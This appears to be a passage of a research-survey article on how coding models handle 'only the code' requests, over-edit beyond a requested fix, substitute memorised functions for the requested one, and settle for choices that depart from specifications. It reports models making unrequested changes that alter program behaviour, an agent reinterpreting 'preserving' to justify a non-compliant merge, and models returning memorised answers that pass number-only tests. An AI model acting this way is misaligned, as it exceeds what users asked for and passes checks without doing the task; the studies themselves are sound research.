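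The two procedures also asked the judges different questions, which may account for some of the gap. The judge of single answers rated informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and was told to ignore formatting. The judge of pairs rated comprehensiveness and usefulness, and was told to treat examples, edge cases and "structured explanation" as signs of a comprehensive answer. Such a judge would prefer a function with three paragraphs around it to the function alone, even if the user had asked for only the function.

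### Does the same happen to code?

It may, but this study gives only weak evidence for it. None of its 40 questions requires writing a program, but the researchers repeated the experiment on MT-Bench, a general set of 80 questions in eight categories, including coding. On the coding questions, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave answers that were 16% to 48% less comprehensive. GPT-4o rated how thorough the answers were, which is a poor measure of whether the code worked, because a correct function with less explanation would score lower.

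Unlike a request for only the code, the constraints also interfere with the code itself. The first line of the medians function, `def medians(a, b)`, contains a comma, so a model that follows a ban on commas has to write strange code or none.

In the same data, Llama's answers to mathematics questions were an exception and did not get worse under the constraints. The researchers attribute this to the answers already being short and formulaic. A five-line function is also short and follows a fixed form, so asking for only the function may be fairly safe. Qwen, however, lost 51% even on mathematics.

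Format restrictions resemble "only the code" more closely than word bans do. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models lost 10% to 15% of their accuracy on reasoning problems when they had to answer in a rigid data format such as JSON. They also cite a 2026 study in which closed models (whose weights are private) largely avoided the loss. Models may lose accuracy because they use the prose to work out the answer. If so, banning prose should hurt most when the problem is hard and the model doesn't reason before it replies. This is a conjecture for code. One could test it directly by giving a model the same programming tasks with and without "only the code" and comparing Pass@1.

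### What developers' published rules say

Under OpenAI's rules, a model asked for only the code should leave out its usual explanation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes most of the Model Spec as guidelines that users and developers can override. In the February 2025 version, the rules with the highest level of authority are those that nobody outside OpenAI can change. The spec describes these as mostly prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, so they don't cover a model's habit of explaining code.

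The difficulty is deciding what the user meant. The version of October 29, 2026 contains a longer discussion of this than earlier versions. According to Mowshowitz, it says the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and consider other evidence of what the person wants. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can and ask for clarification when it needs to. Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed".

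That advice is awkward to apply to "only the code". Covering several meanings would make the reply longer, for example by including versions with and without the import, or a test in case the user wants one. Asking which version the user wants would add text that isn't code. The model should probably pick the most likely reading and send it, because the user can correct a wrong guess with one short message.

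KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, in the same version, OpenAI wants style to depend more on what users prefer. The new pages on context also warn the model against overgeneralising from what it knows about a user. For example, someone who liked explanations last week may still want none today.

The HTML form example in the 2025 Spec is still the clearest guidance on output that a program will read. Its strict rule, to return code without a fence, depends on the developer having ruled out Markdown. So a chat user who asks for "only the code" should normally get a fenced block, and a developer whose program will save the reply should specify that it must not include the fence.

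The current version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models dates from January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. Such a document presumably leaves more to the model's judgment when a user asks for only the code.

### Strict silence or a short warning

One reason to send only the code is that a script may be saving the reply as a file, and it would save any added sentence along with the code. A human reader can skip the sentence, but the instruction is still only useful if it works every time. If the model makes exceptions for sentences it considers important, users have no reliable way to ask for less, and a model trained to give thorough answers will probably make many exceptions. Users who want to know more can ask "anything I should watch out for?" and get an answer in seconds.

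The user has seen the long reply and chosen not to get another. Adding a warning anyway means assuming the user would have made an exception. OpenAI's 2026 Spec says the model should not treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision already made.

But a user can only make an exception for a problem they know about, and in the medians conversation the user had not noticed the mistake. The instruction was about the prose, and it would be strange to read it as a wish not to hear about a bug. The function runs and returns a plausible number, so without a one-sentence warning the mistake might go unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI's 2026 text also supports this side, because it says the model should consider how the user might respond to "overlooked consequences". In the 2025 example about `find_minimum`, OpenAI wanted a note about the bug when the request came from a person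 in a chat, though that person had not asked for code alone.

For the medians function, a model that knows enough to write the warning also knows enough to fix the function, and the user would much rather have two medians than a sentence about why there is only one. The fix doesn't conflict with "only the code", since the first message had asked for two medians. (Improvements that the user never requested are a different matter.) If the user may already have copied the old version, a comment can carry the news:

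```python
from statistics import median

def medians(a, b):
    # One median per list; the earlier version combined them.
    return median(a), median(b)
```

A reply that puts its warning in a code comment contains only code, so it still works if it has no code fence and a program saves it directly as a file. It fails only for a user who also wants no comments, and that user can delete the one line. Some formats don't allow comments, including standard JSON, where adding the warning would break the output.

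Adding a sentence outside the code is more justified when the model can't fix the problem itself. Suppose the user asks for a script that deletes old records, and the script would also delete the only backup. Fixing that might mean changing what the user asked for, but the user might lose their data if the model doesn't mention it. If a person is reading the reply in a chat, the model should include a one-sentence warning even if they asked for "only the code". There is less reason to warn about the empty list, because `median` raises an error when a list has no values, so the user will find out the first time it happens. Most people who asked for only the code would rather not read about it beforehand.

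## Changing more code than the user asked for

Unwanted changes to code take more work to deal with than unwanted text outside it, which the user can skip, because someone has to read each change and decide whether it is safe. About one in ten of the complaint episodes that Tang and colleagues found in agent sessions involved the agent going beyond the request. But logs like these can't be used to measure how much of an edit was unnecessary, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, solved this problem by breaking working code themselves.

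### Measuring an edit against a known fix

Researchers made one or two small changes to the reference solution of each of 400 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems with solutions and tests. A change might turn `<` into `<=`, or `range(n)` into `range(n+1)`. They kept a changed solution only if it failed the original tests. The smallest repair reverses these changes. It edits a single token in half of the tasks and never affects more than two lines.

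Each model then received a single chat message with the task description, the broken function and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." No agent edited files. The word "complete" may have prompted some additions.

The measure counts tokens, which here are the smallest units of Python code, such as a name, a bracket or an operator. The distance between two versions of a function is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Then:

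*excess edit = distance from the buggy code to the model's code − distance from the buggy code to the known fix*

In the medians function from earlier, the buggy line, `return median(a + b)`, has 7 tokens, and the fix, `return median(a), median(b)`, has 10. The change takes one replacement (`+` becomes `)`) and three insertions (a comma, `median` and an opening bracket). The distance is therefore 4/10, or 0.40, and a model that returns exactly this fix has an excess edit of zero.

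Now suppose a model makes the same fix but also puts a check in front of it:

```python
if not a or not b:
    raise ValueError("empty list")
```

The check adds 12 tokens, so the model's version has 22 tokens. It is 16 edits away from the buggy one, a distance of 16/22 = 0.73. The excess edit is 0.73 − 0.40 = 0.33.

The functions in the test are longer, averaging 110 tokens, so the same check would produce a smaller excess. In a function of that length with a one-token fix, an excess of 0.195 corresponds to about 27 added tokens if the model changes nothing else.

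Zhu and colleagues also measured added cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branches and nesting, again relative to the known fix. They calculated both measures only for repairs that passed the tests, so a model couldn't score well by leaving the bug in place.

### Sixty new lines for a one-line bug

In one task, a function had an off-by-one error, and changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 passed them too, but it deleted five lines and added 60. The new code validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled curves. Other frontier models received the same input five times each. Among those that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

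The table shows results for some of the models across all 400 tasks, with reasoning turned on. The last two columns come from a second run, in which the request ended with "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

| Model | Pass@1 | Excess edit | Pass@1, with clause | Excess edit, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
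| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.149 | 89.0% | 0.079 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

Pass@1 alone would not show most of this over-editing. GPT-5.5 repairs more than four in five functions, but its excess edit is four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. The models in this table that edit least also tend to pass most often, so making smaller edits doesn't seem to reduce correctness.

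All of these models now have successors. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of a somewhat newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on programs with one-line bugs. The model passed 86.1% of the tasks, but only 61.5% of the lines it edited counted as necessary.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label what the surplus code does in 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could have several labels.

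| Unrequested change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | Parsing JSON and rejecting infinite values when one condition needed fixing |
| A new way of processing the data | 63.2% | Replacing a simple count with new dictionaries and loops |
| Different outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Writing one JSON array where the function had written one record per line |
| New features | 23.6% | Adding a legend, a grid and average lines to a plot |
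| Backup resources | 3.2% | Hard-coding a word list in case the real one is missing |

These extreme cases make up about 6% of the 8,195 passing repairs from five frontier models, and about a third of the 8,195 had no excess. The shares also depend on which models are in the sample. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 extreme cases, and without them the share with broad checks falls to 53.0%.

Changes to output are probably the most dangerous kind. The function that now writes a single JSON array passed its tests, but it would break any program that reads the file one record at a time.

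Difficulty doesn't explain these large edits. Wrong slice bounds, as in `x[a:b]`, led to the most excess editing of any kind of bug (0.353), although models fixed them 87.4% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small error of this kind makes the surrounding code look suspect.

### What one added clause changed

Asking the models to keep the original code reduced the average excess edit from 0.195 to 0.131 and cut added complexity by 26.6%. Pass@1 rose by 2.3 points. The average covers 50 settings, most of them the same models with and without reasoning. Excess edits fell in all 50, and Pass@1 rose in 40. Correctness may have improved because a model that changes less has fewer chances to break something.

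Two thirds of the excess remained, however. Stricter wording may remove more of it, though the comparison covers only Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The clause asking the model to keep most of the code reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.074. Asking for the smallest possible patch reduced it to 0.035, and limiting the edit to three lines reduced it to 0.024. Pass@1 was slightly higher than with the plain request in each case.

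*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different measure, the share of edited lines that a fix needs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this share was 40 percentage points lower when the prompt didn't ask for minimal edits. For GPT-5.1-Codex, it was only about 40% even when the prompt did ask for them.

Evidence from agents is less encouraging. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) examined 28 systems that repair bugs in whole repositories. Systems explicitly told to keep changes small produced patches that were on average 209% larger than those written by human developers, compared with 191% for systems without that instruction. But the systems also differ in their models and designs, and their builders may have added the instruction because their system wrote large patches. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the instruction would affect any one agent.

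### Why more reasoning or a larger model is not enough

Zhu and colleagues found that, with the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models they compared, but Claude Opus 4.7 edited slightly more when it reasoned. GPT-5.5 added considerably more complexity with reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 followed the instruction to keep the original code less well when it reasoned.

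Increasing model size didn't reliably reduce excess edits either. In the 2024 Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models generally fixed more bugs, but the excess edit rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

One plausible reason is that a model that thinks longer finds more things that might go wrong. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an agent whose plan went through a reviewer and a critic, both language models. The agent had to add one argument to a function that writes tables, and without the review it solved the task in 24 lines. When the plan was reviewed, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting, and the resulting 32-line patch failed the tests.

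In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, extra attempts and test results helped models pass tests more often but did not make their edits more precise. A model can respond to a failed test by rewriting more of the program.

### What training rewards

Tang and colleagues suspected that training rewards passing tests and neglects the limits developers set. Zhan and colleagues tested part of this idea by training Qwen3.5-4B through reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the tests. A one-line fix and a sixty-line rewrite earned the same score if both passed the tests. During training, the average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines.

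On new tasks, the 4B and 9B models changed slightly fewer lines after this training than before, and a 27B model changed slightly more. In all three, a smaller share of the edited lines was necessary. The models already over-edited before this training, perhaps because their maker had trained them with similar rewards. So rewarding models only for passing tests does little to restrain over-editing and may make it worse, but this experiment doesn't show that such rewards caused it originally.

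Zhu and colleagues tested whether training can teach a model to edit less. They compared four training methods on Qwen3-4B, using 4,141 broken programs, and then tested the model on the same kinds of bug and on 20 new kinds. The last column gives scores on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the model scored 32.6% before training.

| Training method | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Pass@1, new bugs | Excess edit, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
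|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training (small repairs preferred over large ones) | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

After supervised fine-tuning on known fixes, the model did very well on the kinds of bugs it had trained on, but most of its repairs failed on new kinds. It apparently learned to reverse particular kinds of damage, and it lost much of its general coding ability. It made very few unnecessary changes when fixing new bugs, but that measurement covers only successful repairs.

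In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 repairs for each program. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a working one scored 0.1 minus its excess edit. The medians fix with the added check has an excess of 0.33, so it would score −0.23, slightly worse than a failed repair. Although that is a harsh penalty for a two-line check, the pass rate on new bugs stayed level with those of the two methods that learned from the model's own repairs. The model also made smaller edits on real Java bugs, where the 4B model's excess edit fell from 0.114 to 0.060, though it could repair only about 7% of those bugs before or after training.

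Supervised fine-tuning can cope well with new bugs, as the second method in the table did. In *PAFT*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) also got better results from supervised training by marking which tokens the model should preserve. Compared with standard fine-tuning, this raised Pass@1 by up to 65.6% and made edits up to 32.6% smaller. Where supervised fine-tuning fails, the cause may be that the model learns to copy a narrow set of supplied fixes.

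Penalising long edits can also reduce correctness. To avoid this, *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) applies the penalty only once a model's repairs are correct often enough. When Zhan and colleagues tried that method, Pass@1 was lower than with a tests-only reward for the 4B model (by 1.8 points) and the 9B model (by 4.6 points), but one point higher for the 27B model. Their own method rewards edited lines that a fix needs instead of penalising length. It reduced the average edit to about three lines, and pass rates were close to or better than those from the tests-only reward.

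### Is the extra validation good engineering?

Someone could defend GPT-5.4's sixty lines on the grounds that real data has missing values and wrong types, five tests cover very little of it, and a user who asks for a working function presumably wants one that won't crash later. On this view, the measure penalises thoroughness.

Zhu and colleagues asked three developers, each with five to ten years of experience, to compare 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. Where a majority favored one repair, it was the one with the smaller excess edit in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness to the original. The second figure is unsurprising because excess edit is nearly a measure of closeness to the original. The first is more informative because it concerns the reviewer's work. But Zhu and colleagues did not ask which version the developers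 would rather have in their own project, and the objection is about that preference.

In a separate audit of 100 working repairs with a large excess, one annotator judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits. The measure therefore wrongly penalizes roughly one in six large edits, in which the model fixed the bug in a different but reasonable way. Some of the edits that the repair did not need might still be useful.

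A stronger reply to the objection is that added checks change what the code does. In the medians example, Python's `median` already raises a `StatisticsError` for an empty list. The added check raises a plain `ValueError` instead, so a program that catches `StatisticsError` and carries on would now crash. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined blocks of agent-written code that the tests didn't need and found that 89% of them changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error.

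Such changes may be unwelcome even when the code passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how often they reject human-written patches. One of their reasons was poor code quality, which included verbose code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

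A broader edit is sometimes better than the smallest one. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The agent changed only the lines that the task used, while the project's developer had defined the missing names once for the whole file. Both versions passed, but later code relied on the developer's names, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because other people wrote that later code to fit the developer's solution. Still, a broad change was a reasonable response to a request to make the library work.

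The scope of the request matters more than the size of the edit. A model asked to fix an off-by-one error can mention in a sentence that the function doesn't handle missing values, and the user can then ask for the check. OpenAI's `find_minimum` example follows the same principle. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* likewise tells users to ask explicitly if they want more than the task strictly requires.

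### From short functions to whole projects

The test by Zhu and colleagues covers Python functions of at most 34 lines of executable code, with small bugs that the researchers planted. It leaves out new features and redesigns, where the user may want a large change. The clause about preserving code is in the first message, so the test doesn't measure how well a model obeys "change only the return line" after it has already written the function.

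In larger projects, much of the extra material is tests and documentation. Goel and colleagues analysed 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who fixed the issue. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which many reviewers would welcome. On DeepSWE, where agents build larger features, 58% of the extra edits were code.

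The researchers removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests to check whether each block was necessary. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the agents' blocks were unnecessary, compared with 14% of the developers'. On a second check, which also compared how the programs behaved, the agents did 4.5 points worse than the developers. That check uses the developer's patch as its reference, so it favours developers.

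These results are compatible with the findings on short functions because the two methods count different things. If a model rewrites a whole function as one continuous block that includes the bug fix, removing the block brings the bug back, so the entire block counts as necessary. Excess edit would count the surplus tokens in that block.

Goel and colleagues also asked each model to justify every part of its finished patch and drop whatever it couldn't justify, which a user could do with a follow-up instruction. About two thirds of what the models dropped was unnecessary, but they found only 35.5% of the unnecessary code, and the deletions broke 1.8% of the patches.

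## Writing a different function from the one requested

An over-edited function still does what the user asked for, whereas a substituted function does something else. A model can arrive at the wrong function in three ways. The request may resemble a well-known problem so closely that the model solves that problem instead. The model may consider a version that meets the request and then choose one that doesn't. Or the request may leave a choice open, and the model fills the gap with a plausible guess that the user didn't want. These causes need different remedies. A clarifying question can settle an open choice, but it does little when the model has mistaken the request for a well-known problem, because nothing in the request is unclear.

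### Telling the three causes apart

The same line, `return median(a + b)`, could come from a memorised puzzle, from reasoning that one combined median is probably enough, or from a vague request such as "the median of these arrays". One way to find the cause is to change one thing and ask again in a new conversation, so that the wrong function is not in the input.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What points to this cause |
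|---|---|---|
| A familiar problem displaced the request | Keep the task, but change the names, the setting and the phrasing | The model now writes the right function |
| The model settled for something else | Before it writes code, ask how you would have to reword the request to match its plan | It names a requirement and a reason for departing from it |
| The request left a gap | Add one sentence that settles the open point | The model now writes the right function, and without the sentence its answers vary |

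These checks adapt methods from separate experiments, and they can mislead. An added sentence may fill a gap in the prompt, but it may also make the prompt less like a known problem, so it helps to check first whether the original wording allowed the function the model wrote. If it did, the cause is probably a gap in the prompt. A model's stated reason is weaker evidence than a change in its code, because it may not be the real reason. A single retry also proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

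Some wrong functions fit none of the three causes because the model attempted the right task and made a mistake. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) asked 15 mostly small models to implement well-known algorithms by name. The average pass rate was 41.2%, and in Python and JavaScript the most common failure was code that ran but returned a wrong answer. In one case, GPT-4o-mini was asked to list the bridges in a network, the links whose removal would split it, and found the right ones but left out the sorting step. Rewording the request would probably not help with a bug like this, since the model was already writing the requested function.

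### When a familiar problem displaces the stated one

Sendyka and colleagues tested whether models would write a different function from the one requested. They adapted a famous problem from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, that asks for the median of two sorted arrays taken together. Their similar-looking request asked the model to "return the medians of the two arrays", without specifying that the arrays were sorted. Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini all returned code for the single median of two sorted arrays.

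This was one prompt, and it kept several features of the original, including the variable names and a broken sentence about running time. It shows that displacement can happen with a readable request, but not how often.

In a larger experiment, the same researchers damaged the text of 20 old LeetCode problems and 20 new ones by adding typos, deleting words or cutting off the end, at ten levels of severity. The new problems dated from March 2025, after all five models had come out. At the three most severe levels, the models solved old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and new problems in none of 900. All five models solved an old problem that broke off after "Given a signed 32-bit integ". Four researchers who looked at samples judged the coding tasks impossible to understand once the damage passed the halfway level.

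The new problems were also harder. With the text intact, the models solved about 33% of them, compared with 61% of the old ones. But if difficulty were the only difference, there should have been roughly 65 successes on the damaged new problems, and there were none. The models must have recognised the old problems from fragments and supplied solutions they had learned.

Models that recognize a familiar problem from fragments of text can write the wrong function when the fragments belong to a different problem. Sendyka and colleagues wrote a task that resembled the median problem but asked which of two joined arrays had more elements. All five models solved the clean version. When the text was damaged, three wrote the median function and two wrote something unrelated.

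#### Fibonacci and Padovan

An older example shows the pull of a familiar function before it changes the output. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the previous two. In the much less common Padovan sequence, each number is the sum of the ones two and three places back. Condensed to one line each, the steps that the two loops repeat are nearly identical:

```python
a, b = b, a + b        # Fibonacci
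a, b, c = b, c, a + b  # Padovan
```

La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025), in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct the beginning of each function to complete. For Padovan, the third most likely next token would have turned the function into Fibonacci. A model that samples among likely tokens will therefore sometimes write the familiar Fibonacci function instead.

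They also asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to predict the output of five classic functions, and then of slightly altered versions. The models were accurate on the classics and much less accurate on the variants, even though the researchers had removed function names that would have identified the originals. Predicting a function's output is a different task from writing the function, but the error is similar, because the model answers for the familiar version instead of the one it was given.

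#### Names and details as cues

A single detail in a prompt can lead a model to write the wrong solution. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) describe a problem about the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus the length of the longest path. A model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 instead of 11. When the researchers deleted the line that limited road lengths to a billion, the model wrote the correct program.

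The researchers think the large bound, together with a warning about overflow elsewhere in the text, suggested a memorised shortcut. They inferred this by comparing prompts and outputs, so it remains an interpretation. With ten models and more than a thousand competition problems, some answers would also improve by chance after any small change to the wording. But the researchers found 47 problems on which at least two models improved and none got worse, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for all of them.

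Function names also seem to be strong cues. On HumanEval, an old set of 164 short Python tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as on the original tasks when researchers reworded the descriptions but kept the function names. When they also replaced the names with vaguer ones, its pass rate fell by 7.3 points. Part of that drop may simply reflect lost information about the task, since a name like `delimiter` is more informative than `filler`.

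### Does it still happen with newer models?

The models that merged the two medians are now outdated, but tests on models from late 2025 and 2026 still find the same weakness. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) takes programming-contest problems with known solutions and alters them so that those solutions fail. For example, a problem may ask for sums over stretches of a fixed list, which a program can find quickly by computing running totals once. The altered version lets the list change between requests, so the running totals go out of date.

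Given only the problem, GPT-5.4 solved 92.3% of the originals and 55.8% of the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 86.5% to 56.5%. The test included 52 altered problems for each model.

Function substitution probably accounts for less than half of that drop. The altered problems need a different algorithm and may be harder. Some differ only in allowing much larger inputs, so the old program would still be correct but too slow. Song and colleagues therefore also report the share of wrong answers that reused the old algorithm, which they give as 19.2% for GPT-5.4 and 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. But 19.2% is 10 out of 52, which suggests that the GPT-5.4 figure is a share of all 52 problems. Reuse would then account for about 43% of GPT-5.4's failures, so on either reading more than half of them have another cause.

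The paper's figures for older models are less reliable. GPT-4o's pass rate on altered problems is 50.0% in one table, 72.7% in another and 39.6% in a third, possibly because the tables cover different subsets of problems.

Asking the models to reason before writing code raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the altered problems to 69.9% and Claude Opus 4.5's to 74.1%, and both reused the old algorithm slightly less often. Showing them the original problem as an example raised their pass rates by about as much, but it also raised the reported rate of reuse, to 27.5% for GPT-5.4. A user who writes "it's like the problem where..." may therefore get a better function on average but also be more likely to get the other problem's solution.

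#### Riddles without a trick

The clearest evidence that memory itself causes the error comes from outside programming. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the explanation is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

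Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly compared with 50.5% of the real ones. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so the scores may understate what they can do with it. Accuracy dropped least between the real and altered riddles for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops.

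The researchers then gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to answer the altered version correctly. One would expect this reversal if the model retrieves the old answer when given the old wording, whereas difficulty alone would not produce it.

#### Whether reasoning helps

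A model can use its reasoning to notice how a request differs from a familiar problem, or to explain the difference away. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered known mathematics problems and puzzles in a similar way. One puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Another asked about a pair of permanently infertile rabbits. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, decided the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and arrived at the Fibonacci sequence.

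To separate displacement from misreading, Jang and colleagues counted only attempts whose early reasoning reflected the altered conditions. Among these attempts on altered contest problems, the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 59.1%, and its reasoning counterpart, QwQ-32B, solved 49.2%. The margins of error overlap, and both models are old. Together with the gains from reasoning in *AlgoBench*, this result suggests that reasoning reduces displacement in some settings but doesn't eliminate it.

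#### What newer models remember

Current models still reproduce a great deal of existing code. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a test in which models build whole programs from scratch, compares their code with the original projects in twelve-token sequences. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each shared more than half of these sequences with the original on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models did not exceed half on any task. The overlap shows that models can still reproduce known code that they could substitute for a requested function, although in this test the known project was also the one requested.

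Sometimes a model remembers a problem's answer and writes a program that returns it, instead of the calculation the user asked for. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) had three inexpensive models write programs for 992 problems from Project Euler, a public series of mathematical puzzles with numerical answers. Some of the programs computed nothing and returned a fixed number. For problems 1 to 100, which people discuss widely online, 44.3% of these numbers matched the published answer. From problem 401 onwards, only 0.1% did, because the models made up a number when they had no answer to remember. A program that returns a correctly remembered answer still passes a test that checks only that number.

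### Settling for something other than the requirement

The infertile rabbits already show a model reading a condition correctly and then replacing it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, study this in agents that work on large software projects. They call it specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. An agent does it when three things are true of a requirement:

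1. The agent considers a choice that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
2. It then commits to another choice that does not.
3. It accepts that second choice, because of some premise that does not follow from the description.

The third condition makes the behaviour hard to catch. The agent has seen the compliant option but has also found a reason to count the other one as acceptable, so "knowingly settling" only partly describes the behaviour.

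#### The `refine` method

In Wang and Zhang's main example, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. If some fields fail to convert, the new feature should keep the ones that worked and record the errors. A method called `refine` then accepts new data, and the task describes it as "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields".

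Suppose an object has three fields, `a`, `b` and `c`, that should all hold whole numbers. In the original data, `a` is 1, but `b` and `c` contain unusable text. The user calls `refine` with new data in which `a` is 5 and `b` is 2. Under the stated requirement, `a` stays 1, `b` becomes 2, and `c` remains a recorded failure.

The agent first planned to apply new data only to the failed fields, which is correct. It then noticed that its planned version would lose the original error for `c`. Nobody had asked it to keep that error, but it wanted to, so it switched to merging all the old data with all the new data. In simplified form:

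```python
merged = {**original, **new_data}
```

This sets `a` to 5, overwriting a field that the method should have preserved. In its reasoning, the agent called the choice "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", then reinterpreted "preserving" to mean that the field still exists in the result. The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

The two aims never conflicted. After Wang and Zhang's intervention, the agent found a version that serves both:

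```python
fixes = {k: v for k, v in new_data.items() if k in failed}
merged = {**original, **fixes}
```

Now `a` stays 1, `b` becomes 2, and `c` keeps its original value and therefore its error. This version passed all 69 tests.

#### Four kinds of reason

Wang and Zhang sort the premises into four types. The examples below are invented and apply each type to the medians function. The last two columns show how often two models reported each type of reason across 113 tasks.

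| Type of reason | Example for the medians function | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation: the words can mean something else | "The medians of the arrays" can mean the median of all the values | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope: a case will not arise | Nobody will pass arrays of different lengths | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard: a weaker version is enough | A rough median is close enough for large arrays | 19 | 32 |
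| Perceived conflict: another requirement stands in the way | The user wants one return line, so the function can return only one number | 13 | 23 |

GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 of the tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These counts do not measure how often the agents would have delivered the wrong thing, because the agents reported before writing any code and the counts include cases where an agent was still undecided. Two language models did most of the classifying, and a researcher checked only the items on which they disagreed.

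#### Why a second look didn't help

Wang and Zhang tested two remedies with GPT-5.6-Luna on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. The obvious one is to have the agent check its plan for mistakes. The other, their own method, has two steps. Just before the agent writes code, the researchers send it a message posing as the people who wrote the task. They say they may revise the description and ask where the agent plans to handle a requirement differently from how it is written, which makes the agent an adviser on the text. They then withdraw that framing, say that the task has not changed, and ask the agent to compare each reported choice with the description, list alternatives and decide again.

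| What the agent did before writing code | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 49 | 43.4% |
| Reviewed its plan for mistakes | 50 | 44.2% |
| Answered a direct question about departures, then reconsidered | 49 | 43.4% |
| Advised on the description, without reconsidering | 54 | 47.8% |
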